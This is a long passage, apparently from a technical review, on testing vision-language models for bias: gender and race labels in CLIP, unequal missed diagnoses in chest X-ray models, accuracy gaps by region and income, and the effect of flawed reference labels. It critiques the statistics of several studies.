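In the usual summary, that the data explains 60–70% of gender bias, the percentage refers to differences between words. If every word were closer to men than the data would suggest, by the same amount, the line would shift but the percentage would stay the same. The remaining 30–40% can't simply be attributed to the model, because noise contributes to it and some of it probably comes from indirect associations in the data. For example, "scrubs" may often accompany women and "surgeon" may often accompany "scrubs", so "surgeon" picks up an association with women that a count of its own captions would miss.

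The gender labels came from a fine-tuned SigLIP model, which sometimes relied on clothing when the person was barely visible. If CLIP relies on the same clothing, the two measurements share an error, and the fit looks better than it should. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who weren't White. The 60–70% figure therefore can't be applied to "criminal" and race.

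### Changing the data or the text

Experiments that change the training data give better evidence of what causes bias. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) tested a fairness-aware way to remove near-duplicate pictures, which are commonly removed to save computing time. This method gave consistently better fairness measures on two datasets of people than ordinary duplicate removal, with no loss on the standard zero-shot benchmarks. The choice of training pictures therefore affects bias. However, the comparison was only with ordinary duplicate removal, and the improvement does not mean that groups were treated equally.

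Balancing the number of men and women in a dataset would not be enough. If a dataset had a million pictures of each, with 9,000 nurses among the women and 1,000 among the men, 90% of its nurses would still be women, and the fit above depends on that share. A developer would have to balance each word separately, and then the words that tend to accompany it. With thousands of words and 14 groups defined by race and gender, many combinations of word and group would have hardly any pictures.

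Users of a finished model sometimes try to remove the bias from the text vectors instead. One method, called Bias Prompts, takes the vectors for words such as "male" and "female" and removes the directions they span from the vector of every class name. If the columns of a matrix $A$ hold those vectors, the basic step multiplies each class vector by

$$P = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

A further adjustment brings pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" closer together. When Al Sahili and colleagues applied the method to the smaller CLIP model, the relative gender gap in crime-related labels on FairFace fell from 1.19 to 0.11. But the share of people labelled as criminals rose from 8% to 28%, so the model became fairer between men and women mainly in that it now mislabelled both. The gap between races also grew, from 1.81 to 2.95.

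Hamidieh and colleagues also found that reducing gender bias can significantly increase racial bias. A user who tries such a fix has to measure every group again, along with the label's overall rate.

### Traits and groups that the usual categories miss

Most of these tests cover gender and race, because the public face datasets have labels for them. Religion and sexual orientation are harder to test, since a face shows neither. A test picture must use another sign, such as a headscarf, a flag or a couple holding hands, and the model may respond to that sign in ways that don't carry over to a plain portrait. According to Ghate and colleagues, a 2023 study by Janghorbani and de Melo, who made the MMBias test, found that a CLIP model linked pictures representing homosexuality to words like "vulgar" and "offending", and pictures representing heterosexuality to words like "blissful".

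For religion, the training data again suggests where to look. Girrbach and colleagues searched for topics that were unusually common in descriptions of each group in LAION-400M. For Middle Eastern men, the leading topics included Islam, weapons and the military. A model trained on these pictures could learn to connect these three topics, though the analysis didn't test whether this happens.

The categories can also hide differences. FairFace has one class for "Indian", which covers people from many regions who look very different. If a model gave a crime-related label to 2% of one half of that group and 16% of the other, the table would show only the 9% average. The Chicago database is broader still, with one category for everyone of Asian descent. An archive with many pictures from one country should therefore split that country's people by region, or by whatever else its records allow,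 instead of relying on the global categories.

Multimodal language models need a separate test. Many of them contain an image encoder from a CLIP-type model, but the answer comes from a language model that developers have trained to avoid offensive replies. Girrbach and colleagues had InternVL3-8B describe the people in LAION-400M, and they report few crime-related words and a positive tone overall. That is encouraging for free descriptions, but the newspaper can't infer from this which occupations the same model would pick from a list, or whether it used the few crime-related words mostly for one group.

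### The check to run

The newspaper should first check whether a careful person could assign each class on its list from the picture alone. "Criminal", "trustworthy" and any sexual orientation fail this test, so there is no reason to include them. Some classes can be rewritten to describe what is visible. For example, "a person in medical scrubs" can replace "nurse", which often has no right answer. Annotators can then check the new label as they would any other.

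If the archive's search page accepts any word, readers can still search for a class after it has been removed from the label list. The newspaper therefore needs to search for the offensive words itself, check who appears in the top 100 results, and block the queries that have no legitimate answer.

For the classes that remain, the next step is to run the exact label list, wording and threshold on a balanced set of faces and on a sample from the archive. People should be assigned to groups based on their own descriptions of themselves or on records, never on the output of the model under test. The newspaper can then tabulate how often each label is applied by gender, race and age, and by their combinations, and include the number of portraits in each group. With 100 portraits per group, a gap between 12% and 8% could well be chance, because the margin of error is about eight points either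 way. With 1,000 per group, the margin is under three.

The next step is to add one or two neutral classes, such as "a person" or "a child", reword the other classes, and count each group's labels again. If the gap between groups disappears, the original list caused it and the new list is better. If the gap remains but the groups have swapped places, no version of the list is safe for comparing them.

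With a multimodal language model, the list should also include "cannot tell from the picture", and the newspaper should count how often each group gets that answer, as it does for the other labels. If the model gives that answer about occupation for 90% of women but only 60% of men, most of the people labelled as executives in the archive will still be men.

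## Comparing missed diagnoses across patient groups

Unlike most labels on a portrait, a diagnosis has a correct answer, so researchers can compare error rates between groups directly. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for CheXzero, a version of OpenAI's CLIP trained further on X-rays and written reports from a Boston hospital. CheXzero detected disease about as well as radiologists, but its missed diagnoses were spread less evenly across patient groups than theirs.

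### The CheXzero study

For each disease, CheXzero compares an X-ray with two texts, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and turns the similarities into a score. A score above a threshold counts as disease. For each disease, Yang and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest sensitivity plus specificity on separate validation data, and used it for all patients.

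The researchers tested the model on five collections of X-rays, three from the United States, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. For 666 images from CheXpert, the Stanford collection, they also had diagnoses from three radiologists. They measured the model's performance on these images by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened shadow around the heart), 0.919 for lung opacity and 0.938 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

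The researchers then compared false-negative rates (the share of true cases that the model misses) between women and men, between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, between Black and White patients, and between Black women and White men. For all three findings, the model's gaps were larger than the radiologists' average gaps.

For MIMIC, the Boston collection, the comparison used the label "no finding", so a false positive is an ill patient whom the model labels healthy. This happened more often to women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. The gap between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 was about 20 percentage points, and with more than 25,000 images in each group, sampling error can't explain it. In PadChest, the Spanish collection, 31 of 48 findings had a gap of more than 5 points between the sexes.

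### One threshold for everyone

In MIMIC, the groups with the most missed disease also had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had found the same pattern in models trained on labelled X-rays. They argued that only selective underdiagnosis explains this pattern, because random errors would increase both missed diagnoses and false alarms.

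Random errors would raise both, but a single threshold can also produce the pattern, even when the model separates ill from healthy people equally well in every group. Suppose a model gives scores from 0 to 100 and flags any score above 50. Among patients over 80, ill patients score 60 on average and healthy patients score 40. Among patients under 40, the averages are 55 and 35. Within each of these four sets of patients, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

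| | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80, threshold 50 | 16% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Under 40, threshold 50 | 31% | 7% | 0.92 |
| Under 40, threshold 45 | 16% | 16% | 0.92 |

With the threshold at 50, the model misses almost twice as many of the younger patients. Those patients go untreated whatever the cause, so the harm is real. But the remedy could be as simple as a lower threshold for people under 40. (Lowering it to 45 for everyone would also work for the young, at the price of flagging 31% of healthy people over 80.)

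Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found this in real data in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, which used models trained on labelled X-rays. On MIMIC, their model wrongly labelled 25% of ill Black patients as healthy, against 19% of ill White patients. It also correctly labelled 80% of healthy Black patients as healthy, against 75% of healthy White patients, and the AUC was 0.85 for both groups. When the researchers resampled the test images so that the racial groups matched in age and in how common disease was, the rates of ill patients labelled healthy became 21% and 20%. But matching hardly helped for pleural effusion. The model missed 21% of cases in Black patients and 16% in White patients before matching, and 20% and 15% after.

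Matching can help because some groups have more advanced disease than others. Suppose a model finds 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones, regardless of the patient's age. If 80% of older patients' cases are advanced but only 30% of younger patients' are, the model misses 12% of cases in the older group and about 30% in the younger group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when groups differ like this, even the best possible model will generally have unequal error rates. They recommend adding a comparison that controls for such differences, for instance by reweighting the patients. A difference in how common the disease is would not by itself make error rates unequal if the model sees only the image, ill patients look alike in both groups, and healthy patients do too.

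The 2021 study drew at least two published comments, one of them titled *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022). In the other, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker object to the study's single threshold and its reference labels. If doctors overlooked disease in one group, and the labels come from their reports, a model is marked right when it repeats the oversight and wrong when it finds the disease. The paper by Yang and colleagues seems to have drawn no published reply. Its MIMIC results have the same weakness in their labels, which software extracted from reports, but its results on the 666 CheXpert images don't, because radiologists labelled those images.

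AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can help show how much of CheXzero's gap comes from the threshold. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-type models, including CheXzero, on 8,950 MIMIC images. AUC generally varied with age and much less with sex and race, apart from erratic results for Asian patients, of whom few had each disease. So the threshold probably doesn't explain all of the age gap, but it could explain much of the gaps by sex and race. They also found that CheXzero's probabilities were all clustered around 0.5, so a small shift in scores between groups moves many patients across the threshold.

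The radiologists' results suggest that subtler disease in younger patients or women doesn't explain the model's misses. The radiologists read the same 666 images, so they should have missed more disease in those groups too if it were harder to see. This is the best evidence in the study that something is wrong with the model itself, but it isn't conclusive, because a radiologist who misses very few cases can't have a large gap between groups.

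Shortcuts may also explain why a model misses more diagnoses in one group than in another. Five of the six models that Sourget and colleagues tested recognised a collapsed lung better when the X-ray also showed a chest drain. Drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so these models do best on patients who have already been diagnosed. If one group tends to get drains later than another, such a model will miss more of that group's cases.

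### Does the model use age, sex and race?

Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict patients' age, sex and race from CheXzero's internal features. It reached an AUC of 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40, 0.92 for sex and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. Three radiologists who looked at 480 of the X-rays could usually tell the patient's sex, but did much worse on age and were barely better than guessing on race. The researchers suggest that the demographic information in CheXzero's features might cause it to miss diagnoses more often in some groups than in others.

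A model might use race to predict disease, but Glocker and colleagues explain why training a new classifier to predict race from the model's features can't show that it does. Suppose the model has two features, and disease depends on their sum while race depends on their difference. A new classifier trained on both features can predict race perfectly, even though the disease score doesn't use it. Being able to predict race from the features is therefore necessary for the model to use race, but not sufficient.

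Yang and colleagues tried adding the patient's group to the text, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

### Small groups and very small p-values

The comparison with radiologists is based on few patients. About 5% of CheXpert's images show Black patients. If the 666 test images have the same make-up, about 36 show Black patients and perhaps 17 show Black women. Only the women who have the disease are used to measure missed diagnoses. Yet Yang and colleagues report that the model's gap between White men and Black women on enlarged cardiomediastinum was larger than the radiologists' gap, with p = 1.58 × 10⁻²⁰⁶.

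P-values that small are hard to get from 666 images. If each image were equally likely to count for or against the model, the probability of all 666 counting against it would be 2⁻⁶⁶⁶, or about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yang and colleagues describe 1,000 repetitions of the bootstrap, a method that draws 666 images at random from the same 666, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the gap is. They also describe a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another. They probably ran this test on the 1,000 bootstrap results, which would explain the p-values.

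In that case the p-values mean very little. Say the model's gap is 10 points and the radiologists' is 7, each with a standard error of 5. That 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. But a rank-sum test on 1,000 repetitions for each would give a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, and using 10,000 repetitions would lower it further without adding any patients.

Some of the confidence intervals look too narrow as well. The largest sex gap in PadChest was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with an interval from 22.5 to 26.0. The finding had 102 images. If half were of women, the margin should be somewhere between 12 and 19 points either way, not 2. With so few images, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 points about half the time, so the count of 31 findings out of 48 is hard to judge without the number of cases behind each. (For a finding with thousands of images, a gap of 5 points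 would be solid.)

The most striking figure is an age gap of 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, which are breathing tubes in the neck. The model found every tube in one age group and none in the other. There were 163 images across all ages. If they divided by age as PadChest does overall, about 14 came from patients aged 18 to 40 and 38 from patients over 80, and chance couldn't explain the gap. It could if there were only two images in one group and three in the other. People with these tubes tend to have many X-rays, so several images may come from the same person, and the count to report is patients rather than images. A tube also isn't a disease, so overlooking one is a model error but not a missed diagnosis.

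### Changing race and sex in the text

Another design keeps each case fixed and changes only the patient's stated race and sex, which removes other differences between patients. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, took 286 published quiz cases and wrote eight versions of each, such as "Asian male" and "White female". They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on every version, using either a written description of the images or the images themselves. With three prompting strategies and three repeats, they collected 123,552 responses.

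Accuracy varied far more between models and inputs than between patient groups. Across all groups and prompts, GPT-5 was right 80.5% to 82.3% of the time with written descriptions and 48.3% to 51.4% of the time with images. The other two models scored between 53% and 58% with descriptions and between 24% and 29% with images.

Horiuchi and colleagues ran 288 comparisons between groups, found 14 significant differences at the 5% level, and concluded that the models showed racial and sex bias. But 5% of 288 is 14.4, so chance alone would produce about as many significant differences if the models had no bias. The smallest p-value was about 0.02, whereas a simple correction for 288 tests (dividing 0.05 by 288) would require a p-value below 0.0002. The researchers made no correction because they did not want to miss real differences, and they concede that they may have overestimated the bias.

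The 14 differences don't suggest a consistent bias. Six of them concerned female patients in the runs with images and the basic prompt. In those six, GPT-5 did worse on Black patients than on White or Hispanic patients, Claude did worse on Asian patients than on White or Hispanic patients, and Gemini did better on Hispanic patients than on White or Black patients.

The basic prompt produced ten of the significant differences. Telling the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results produced four, and telling it to think step by step produced none. Horiuchi and colleagues suggest that step-by-step prompting may reduce bias. Chance alone would produce about five significant differences per prompt, so ten and zero are somewhat unusual. However, the comparisons overlap, so one unlucky result for a group can make two or three of them significant at once. Showing that a prompt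 reduces bias would require comparing the size of the gaps under each prompt, not the number that are significant.

A larger study of text-only cases found even less evidence of bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in that part of the study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of model mattered much more. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. The study can't rule out bias in opioid decisions, though, because its first part, which used four models, could not exclude differences of about 20 points.

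Language models also change their answers when nothing in the prompt has changed. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu et al., 2026) measured how often clinical models chose a different action on a rerun, and found rates from 2.5% to 23.7% across five models. If 10% of answers change when "male" becomes "female", and 10% also change when the same prompt is rerun, there is no sign that the word had any effect.

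None of these results shows that a model reads X-rays equally well for all patient groups. Swapping a word shows how the model responds to that word. It can't reveal whether the model reads images of women's chests less accurately, because the image stays the same in all eight versions. A hospital that plans to use a multimodal language model on X-rays needs to run the word-swap test and also compare missed diagnoses across patient groups.

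### What a clinical check must report

For each disease and each group, a hospital should report how many patients had the disease, how many of them the model missed, how many healthy patients it flagged, and the AUC. The counts matter as much as the rates, because 2 misses out of 5 and 200 out of 500 are both 40%. Each rate needs a confidence interval, and the report should state how many comparisons the hospital made. Comparing the model's misses with radiologists' misses on the same images is also useful, as is repeating the group comparison among patients of similar age and disease severity.

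The report also has to give the threshold and explain how the hospital chose it. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed an X-ray model's thresholds for five rare findings without changing its scores. On 1,500 test images from Vietnam, the average miss rate for these findings fell from 47% to 27%, and the rate in the worst age group fell from 63% to 13%. But alarms for these findings rose from 5 to 39 per 100 X-rays, which few radiology departments could check. A compromise gave 18 alarms per 100 X-rays and a miss rate of 31%.

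Patients without a recorded group need their own row. In that test, age was missing for 69% of the images, which probably explains why even the worst age group had a lower miss rate than the overall average.

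## Testing images from other regions, incomes and cultures

Models also make more mistakes on photographs from some places than from others. Sometimes a common object looks different from the examples a model has seen, so a model trained mostly on metal gas ranges may not recognise a clay stove. Other objects are found mainly in one region. The nadaswaram, a wind instrument from southern India, probably appears in few English captions, and a London museum's class list might include only "oboe", "flute" and "trumpet". Better recognition would fix the stove labels, but labelling the nadaswaram correctly also requires adding it to the class list.

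*GIVL* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) points out that unrelated things from different places can also look alike. For example, a round red Chinese paper cutting resembles a frisbee, and sugar cane resembles a flute.

### English captions and Western test pictures

Suppose a development agency wants to use photographs of homes in twenty countries to find out what households own. The closest public test is Dollar Street, a set of 38,479 photographs of household objects and activities from 63 countries. Each photograph comes with the household's monthly income, which ranges from $27 to $19,671 after adjustment for local prices, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025).

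The GeoDE dataset has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. *GeoDE* (2023) describes a search for objects whose appearance varies between regions, with candidates such as stoves and footstools, and the exclusion of wild animals that don't live in every region. The dataset therefore tests whether a model recognizes widespread kinds of object when they look unfamiliar, rather than whether it knows concepts specific to one place. For local concepts, a subset of the Google Landmarks Dataset covers 884 landmarks in 84 countries.

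Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, used these sets to test a common step in preparing training data, which is to throw out every picture whose caption isn't in English. They trained SigLIP models on English pairs only, on pairs from the whole world, and on the worldwide pairs with captions machine-translated into English. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent:

| | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
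|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

Models trained only on English data did best on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, and worst on the other benchmarks. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would therefore keep the English-only filter. But models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English data could match the English-only models on the Western benchmarks and still did better on the others.

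The largest difference was on landmarks. The English-only model labeled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and the cathedral of São Paulo as a basilica in Montreal. On household objects, worldwide data without translation improved scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Translation probably helped because the class names in these tests are in English. Native speakers of five languages chose the concepts for another test, where translated worldwide data raised accuracy for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili.

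Accuracy differed much more between households than between training sets. The English-only model was right on 29.9% of Dollar Street pictures from homes with less than $200 a month and on 62.4% of those from homes with more than $1,998. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, so the English filter explains about five points of it.

A gap like this would badly mislead the agency. Suppose 80% of homes in both income groups own a toothbrush, and the model detects 29.9% of the toothbrushes in poor homes and 62.4% of those in rich ones. Even with no false positives, it would detect toothbrushes in only 24% of poor homes and 50% of rich ones, and the agency would conclude that rich households are about twice as likely to own one.

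Error rates on Dollar Street probably overstate how often models are wrong. Researchers match 96 of its topics to ImageNet classes, but the matches are loose. Some pictures also fit more than one class, so a correct answer can be marked wrong. If objects in poorer homes more often serve several purposes, this could also explain part of the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes.

### A hundred times more data

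Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether more data would solve the problem. They trained SigLIP models in three sizes on 1, 10 and 100 billion different image-text pairs, with no filter for language or quality. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, so the smaller sets went round many times. These are the largest model's accuracies on Dollar Street, in per cent:

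| Monthly income | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 32.3 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| $200–685 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 48.2 |
| $685–1,998 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 62.2 |
| Over $1,998 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 66.1 |

(Most tables in the paper list error rates, but its breakdown by income and region lists accuracy.)

Training on a hundred times more data raised accuracy on images from the poorest homes by less than two points, and the gap between the poorest and richest homes stayed at 32 points. The gap between regions on GeoDE fell for all three model sizes, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that scale reduces disparity holds between regions, but the gap between income groups clearly narrowed only for the smallest model.

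When trained on 100 billion pairs, the largest model was right on 93.6% of GeoDE's African photographs and 96.3% of its European ones, so its error rate was about 70% higher on the African photographs. This 2.7-point gap is still small compared with the one on Dollar Street, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the two sets contain different objects and photographs. An agency that checked its labels only by region could easily miss a much larger difference by income.

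The paper's main claim is that results on cultural tests keep improving with scale even after Western benchmarks have levelled off. Most of that improvement came from geolocalisation, in which a simple classifier uses the model's image vectors to guess where a photograph comes from, after training on ten examples per place. Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs raised the largest model's geolocalisation accuracy on Dollar Street from 40.9% to 46.3%. Its accuracy at naming the objects in the photographs, which is the relevant measure for someone who needs labels, rose only from 51.4% to 52.6%.

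Better model designs don't seem to close the income gap either. *STAMP* (2026), which introduces a method for predicting how well models will do on new kinds of data, reports that the better models gained more on photographs from higher-income households. The paper used 1,600 Dollar Street pictures from households with incomes from $210 to $1,841, so it left out the poorest homes.

### When an older model chooses the training data

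Wang and colleagues also tested the practice of letting one model select the training data for the next. From their English pairs they took 5 billion that the original CLIP scored as good matches, 5 billion that a second filter selected, and 5 billion at random. The second filter was a model they had trained to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. They then trained a model on each set, with these accuracies in per cent:

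| | Random pairs | CLIP's selection | Second filter's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Dollar Street | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| GeoDE | 93.8 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Guessing the country of a GeoDE photograph | 31.2 | 21.8 | 13.2 |

CLIP's selection lowered the average error from 23.2% to 22.1% across all the Western benchmarks but raised it from 49.5% to 55.0% across six cultural tests. Geolocalisation again accounts for most of the increase. The error rose by about nine points on the three geolocalisation tests and by less than two on the three that involve naming objects or landmarks. With only one model per set, differences of a point or two could be chance.

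On Dollar Street, CLIP's selection lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for the richest group of homes but only 0.8 for the poorest. The second filter improved accuracy on household objects but nearly halved it on landmarks, so a filter can remove one kind of local knowledge and leave another intact.

Such losses may compound from one model to the next. Suppose a web crawl holds 900,000 pictures of metal stoves and 100,000 of clay ones. The filter recognizes clay stoves less accurately, gives them lower scores, and keeps 30% of the metal stoves but only 10% of the clay ones. The next model then trains on 270,000 metal stoves and 10,000 clay ones, so clay's share falls from 10% to 3.6%. If accuracy follows the logarithm of the number of examples, it drops about twice as many points for clay stoves as for metal ones. When developers use that model as the next filter, it may score clay stoves lower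 still.

Developers usually apply each new filter to a new crawl, in which clay stoves are back at 10%, so the losses don't necessarily multiply. They grow only if each filter is worse at clay stoves than the one before. The experiment by Wang and colleagues covers one round of this loop, so it doesn't show whether successive filters get worse.

### Knowing the name but not the picture

A multimodal language model may mislabel a picture of a nadaswaram because it never learned what the instrument is, or because it can define the instrument but not recognise it. To distinguish these causes, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,090 cultural concepts and 3,216 pictures in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. They gave each model a concept's name and asked for a short definition, and separately showed it a picture and asked for the name.

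GPT-5.2 scored 90.5% on the definitions but only 44.6% on the pictures. Larger models were mostly better at defining. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL model tested, the definition score rose from 56.2% to 77.4%, while the picture score rose only from 34.6% to 36.3%. Models recognised concepts they could define more often than concepts they couldn't, but the correlation was weak.

Naming a picture from memory is harder than defining a given word, which explains part of the gap. A user who supplies a class list makes recognition easier and may get much better results than 44.6%. Still, a good answer to "Do you know what a nadaswaram is?" is weak evidence that a model will label one correctly. The test was only in English and included few concepts from some regions, with 24 from western Africa and 23 from South America, compared with 199 from eastern Asia.

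Fixing the failures one at a time isn't practical yet. Nikandrou and colleagues could correct almost any single recognition error by editing the model, but performance had dropped sharply by the 50th consecutive edit.

Models also misdate historical objects. In *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026) found that, given four options, GPT-5.2 chose the right period for Indian artefacts 65% of the time. They tested no European artefacts, so the model may have difficulty dating old objects in general.

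### Whose ratings a model matches

Some labels are judgements that differ between cultures. Americans tend to associate food from a convenience store with low quality, while people in mainland China often see it as fresh and reliable. For *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected 626 such cases, half with American images and half with Chinese ones, and had five American and five Chinese judges rate them from 1 to 5. Judges from the same country largely agreed with each other. The Americans rated the American images 2.2 points higher on average than the Chinese ones, and the Chinese judges rated the Chinese images 0.85 points higher than the American ones.

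Six multimodal models, three American and three Chinese, barely distinguished between the American and Chinese images. Their ratings of the American images were slightly closer to the American judges' ratings than to the Chinese judges'. Their ratings of the Chinese images differed from the American judges' by 1.83 points on average and from the Chinese judges' by 0.94.

The models' ratings could be closer to the Chinese judges' simply because the models rarely gave low scores, so the closer match doesn't show that they have Chinese tastes. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2. If the American judges give a picture 1.5 and the Chinese judges give it 3.5, a model that rates every picture 3 will be closer to the Chinese judges. On pictures that the Chinese judges rated lower than the American judges did, the models would probably be closer to the American judges.

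Telling the models to answer as an American helped a little, but on the Chinese images, five of the six still gave ratings closer to those of the Chinese judges. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to a separate cultural bias. I am less sure, because even with this instruction the models gave low ratings to at most 27% of the items that the American judges had rated low, so their reluctance to give low ratings could also explain it. Showing the models five rated examples didn't help, and the developer's country shifted the results by only about 0.1 points. The study is small, with ten judges, and its images were AI-generated. A pilot with 30 pairs of real photographs found a weaker version of the same pattern.

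In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 15 models wrote critiques of artworks, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the critiques from 1 to 5 against ones written by experts. Critiques of Western works scored 0.39 points higher than critiques of Chinese works, and 13 of the 15 models did better on Western works. The gap was the same when the comparison included only landscape paintings.

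Either the models write worse about Chinese art or the judge scores such writing more harshly. To test which, Yu and colleagues hid the culture tag from the judge in a pilot with 50 critiques. The score gap grew from 0.54 to 0.61, and they concluded that the judge wasn't biased. But the judge can still infer the culture from a critique that discusses Ming-dynasty brushwork, so the pilot is weak evidence for that conclusion. Human raters agreed only moderately, and least on the dimensions that require cultural interpretation.

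Lee and colleagues point out that developers use ratings like these to train later models. Bias in the judge model can then pass to those models, much as a filter's systematic errors can.

### Checking labels with local people

The agency should first break down the model's accuracy by country and income together. Suppose the model is right on 40% of pictures from poor homes and 65% from rich ones, in every country. If poor homes supply 80% of one country's pictures and 20% of another's, the model scores 45% in the first country and 60% in the second. Someone who saw only the results by country would conclude that the model is worse at recognizing the first country's objects, when it does equally well on homes of similar income in both.

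People who live where the images were taken should help write the class list, since they know which objects it lacks. They should also supply the reference labels, because an annotator from elsewhere may make the same mistake as the model. Annotators need to know the particular community as well as the country, since a student in Nairobi may not recognise a tool that is common among farmers in northern Kenya.

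Running the list in the local language, with class names from a native speaker, is also worthwhile. The labels may get better or much worse. Wang and colleagues' largest model picked a correct caption for a photograph 78% of the time in German, 26% in Swahili and under 1% in Maori. But switching between English and Chinese prompts made little difference with the multimodal language models in *Jury Duty*. If the English and Swahili names give different labels for a picture, the local reference label shows which to trust.

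Local people may still disagree with the agency about what a class means, such as whether three stones around a fire count as a stove. *Culture Affordance Atlas* avoids this problem by describing Dollar Street's objects by their function. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and 21 people in seven countries checked them against the pictures, with agreement above 85% in every country. That is only about three people per country, but the approach is sensible. With a class such as "something people cook on", the agency can compare ownership across countries. If it is studying indoor smoke, however, it needs separate classes for gas ranges and open fires. The agency has to define its classes to suit its research question, and local people can then say which objects fit them.

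For judgements such as whether a meal looks appetising, the two groups will disagree however the terms are defined. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a model's agreement with each group separately, and they warn against using their data to rank cultures by correctness. Averaging the two groups' ratings doesn't solve the problem, because a model would then score best by giving a rating that neither group holds. If American judges give a meal 1.5 and Chinese judges give it 4, for example, the reference label would be 2.75.

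## Collecting reference labels that can be trusted

The biologist, the hospital and the development agency all judge a model by comparing its labels with reference labels, which can be wrong too. Suppose a model labels all of the biologist's photographs correctly, but the annotators who made the reference labels got 4% of the daytime pictures and 16% of the night-time ones wrong. The model's measured accuracy is then 96% by day and 84% by night, and she would wrongly conclude that it is less accurate at night. A second model that made exactly the same mistakes as the annotators would score 100% on both sets of pictures.

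### Relabelling ImageNet

ReImageNet, a corrected version of ImageNet that Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026, has new labels for the 50,000 photographs researchers use to test classifiers. The original labels, from 2012, usually came from the search term that had found the picture, and crowd workers only confirmed or rejected them. For ReImageNet, seven trained annotators drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight and gave it a class, so a picture could have several labels.

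About 12% of the original labels proved wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In addition, 33.3% of the photographs have several valid labels. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all of which are ImageNet classes. Under the new labels, "desk" counts as a correct answer for this picture instead of an error.

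The table shows accuracy in per cent on the photographs that contain at least one of the classes.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5 | 74.9 |
| SigLIP2-g | CLIP-type | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.1 | 88.2 |
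| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3 | 91.4 |

The multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 points, while the models trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.2. This is probably because the training labels have the same kinds of mistakes as the old test labels. If many training pictures labelled "canoe" show kayaks, a model learns to call kayaks canoes. Those answers count as correct under the old test labels but wrong under the new ones, which cancels much of what the model gains elsewhere.

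Models with high accuracy also have less room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation. SigLIP2-g and EfficientNetV2 started within half a point of each other, and SigLIP2-g gained about twice as much.

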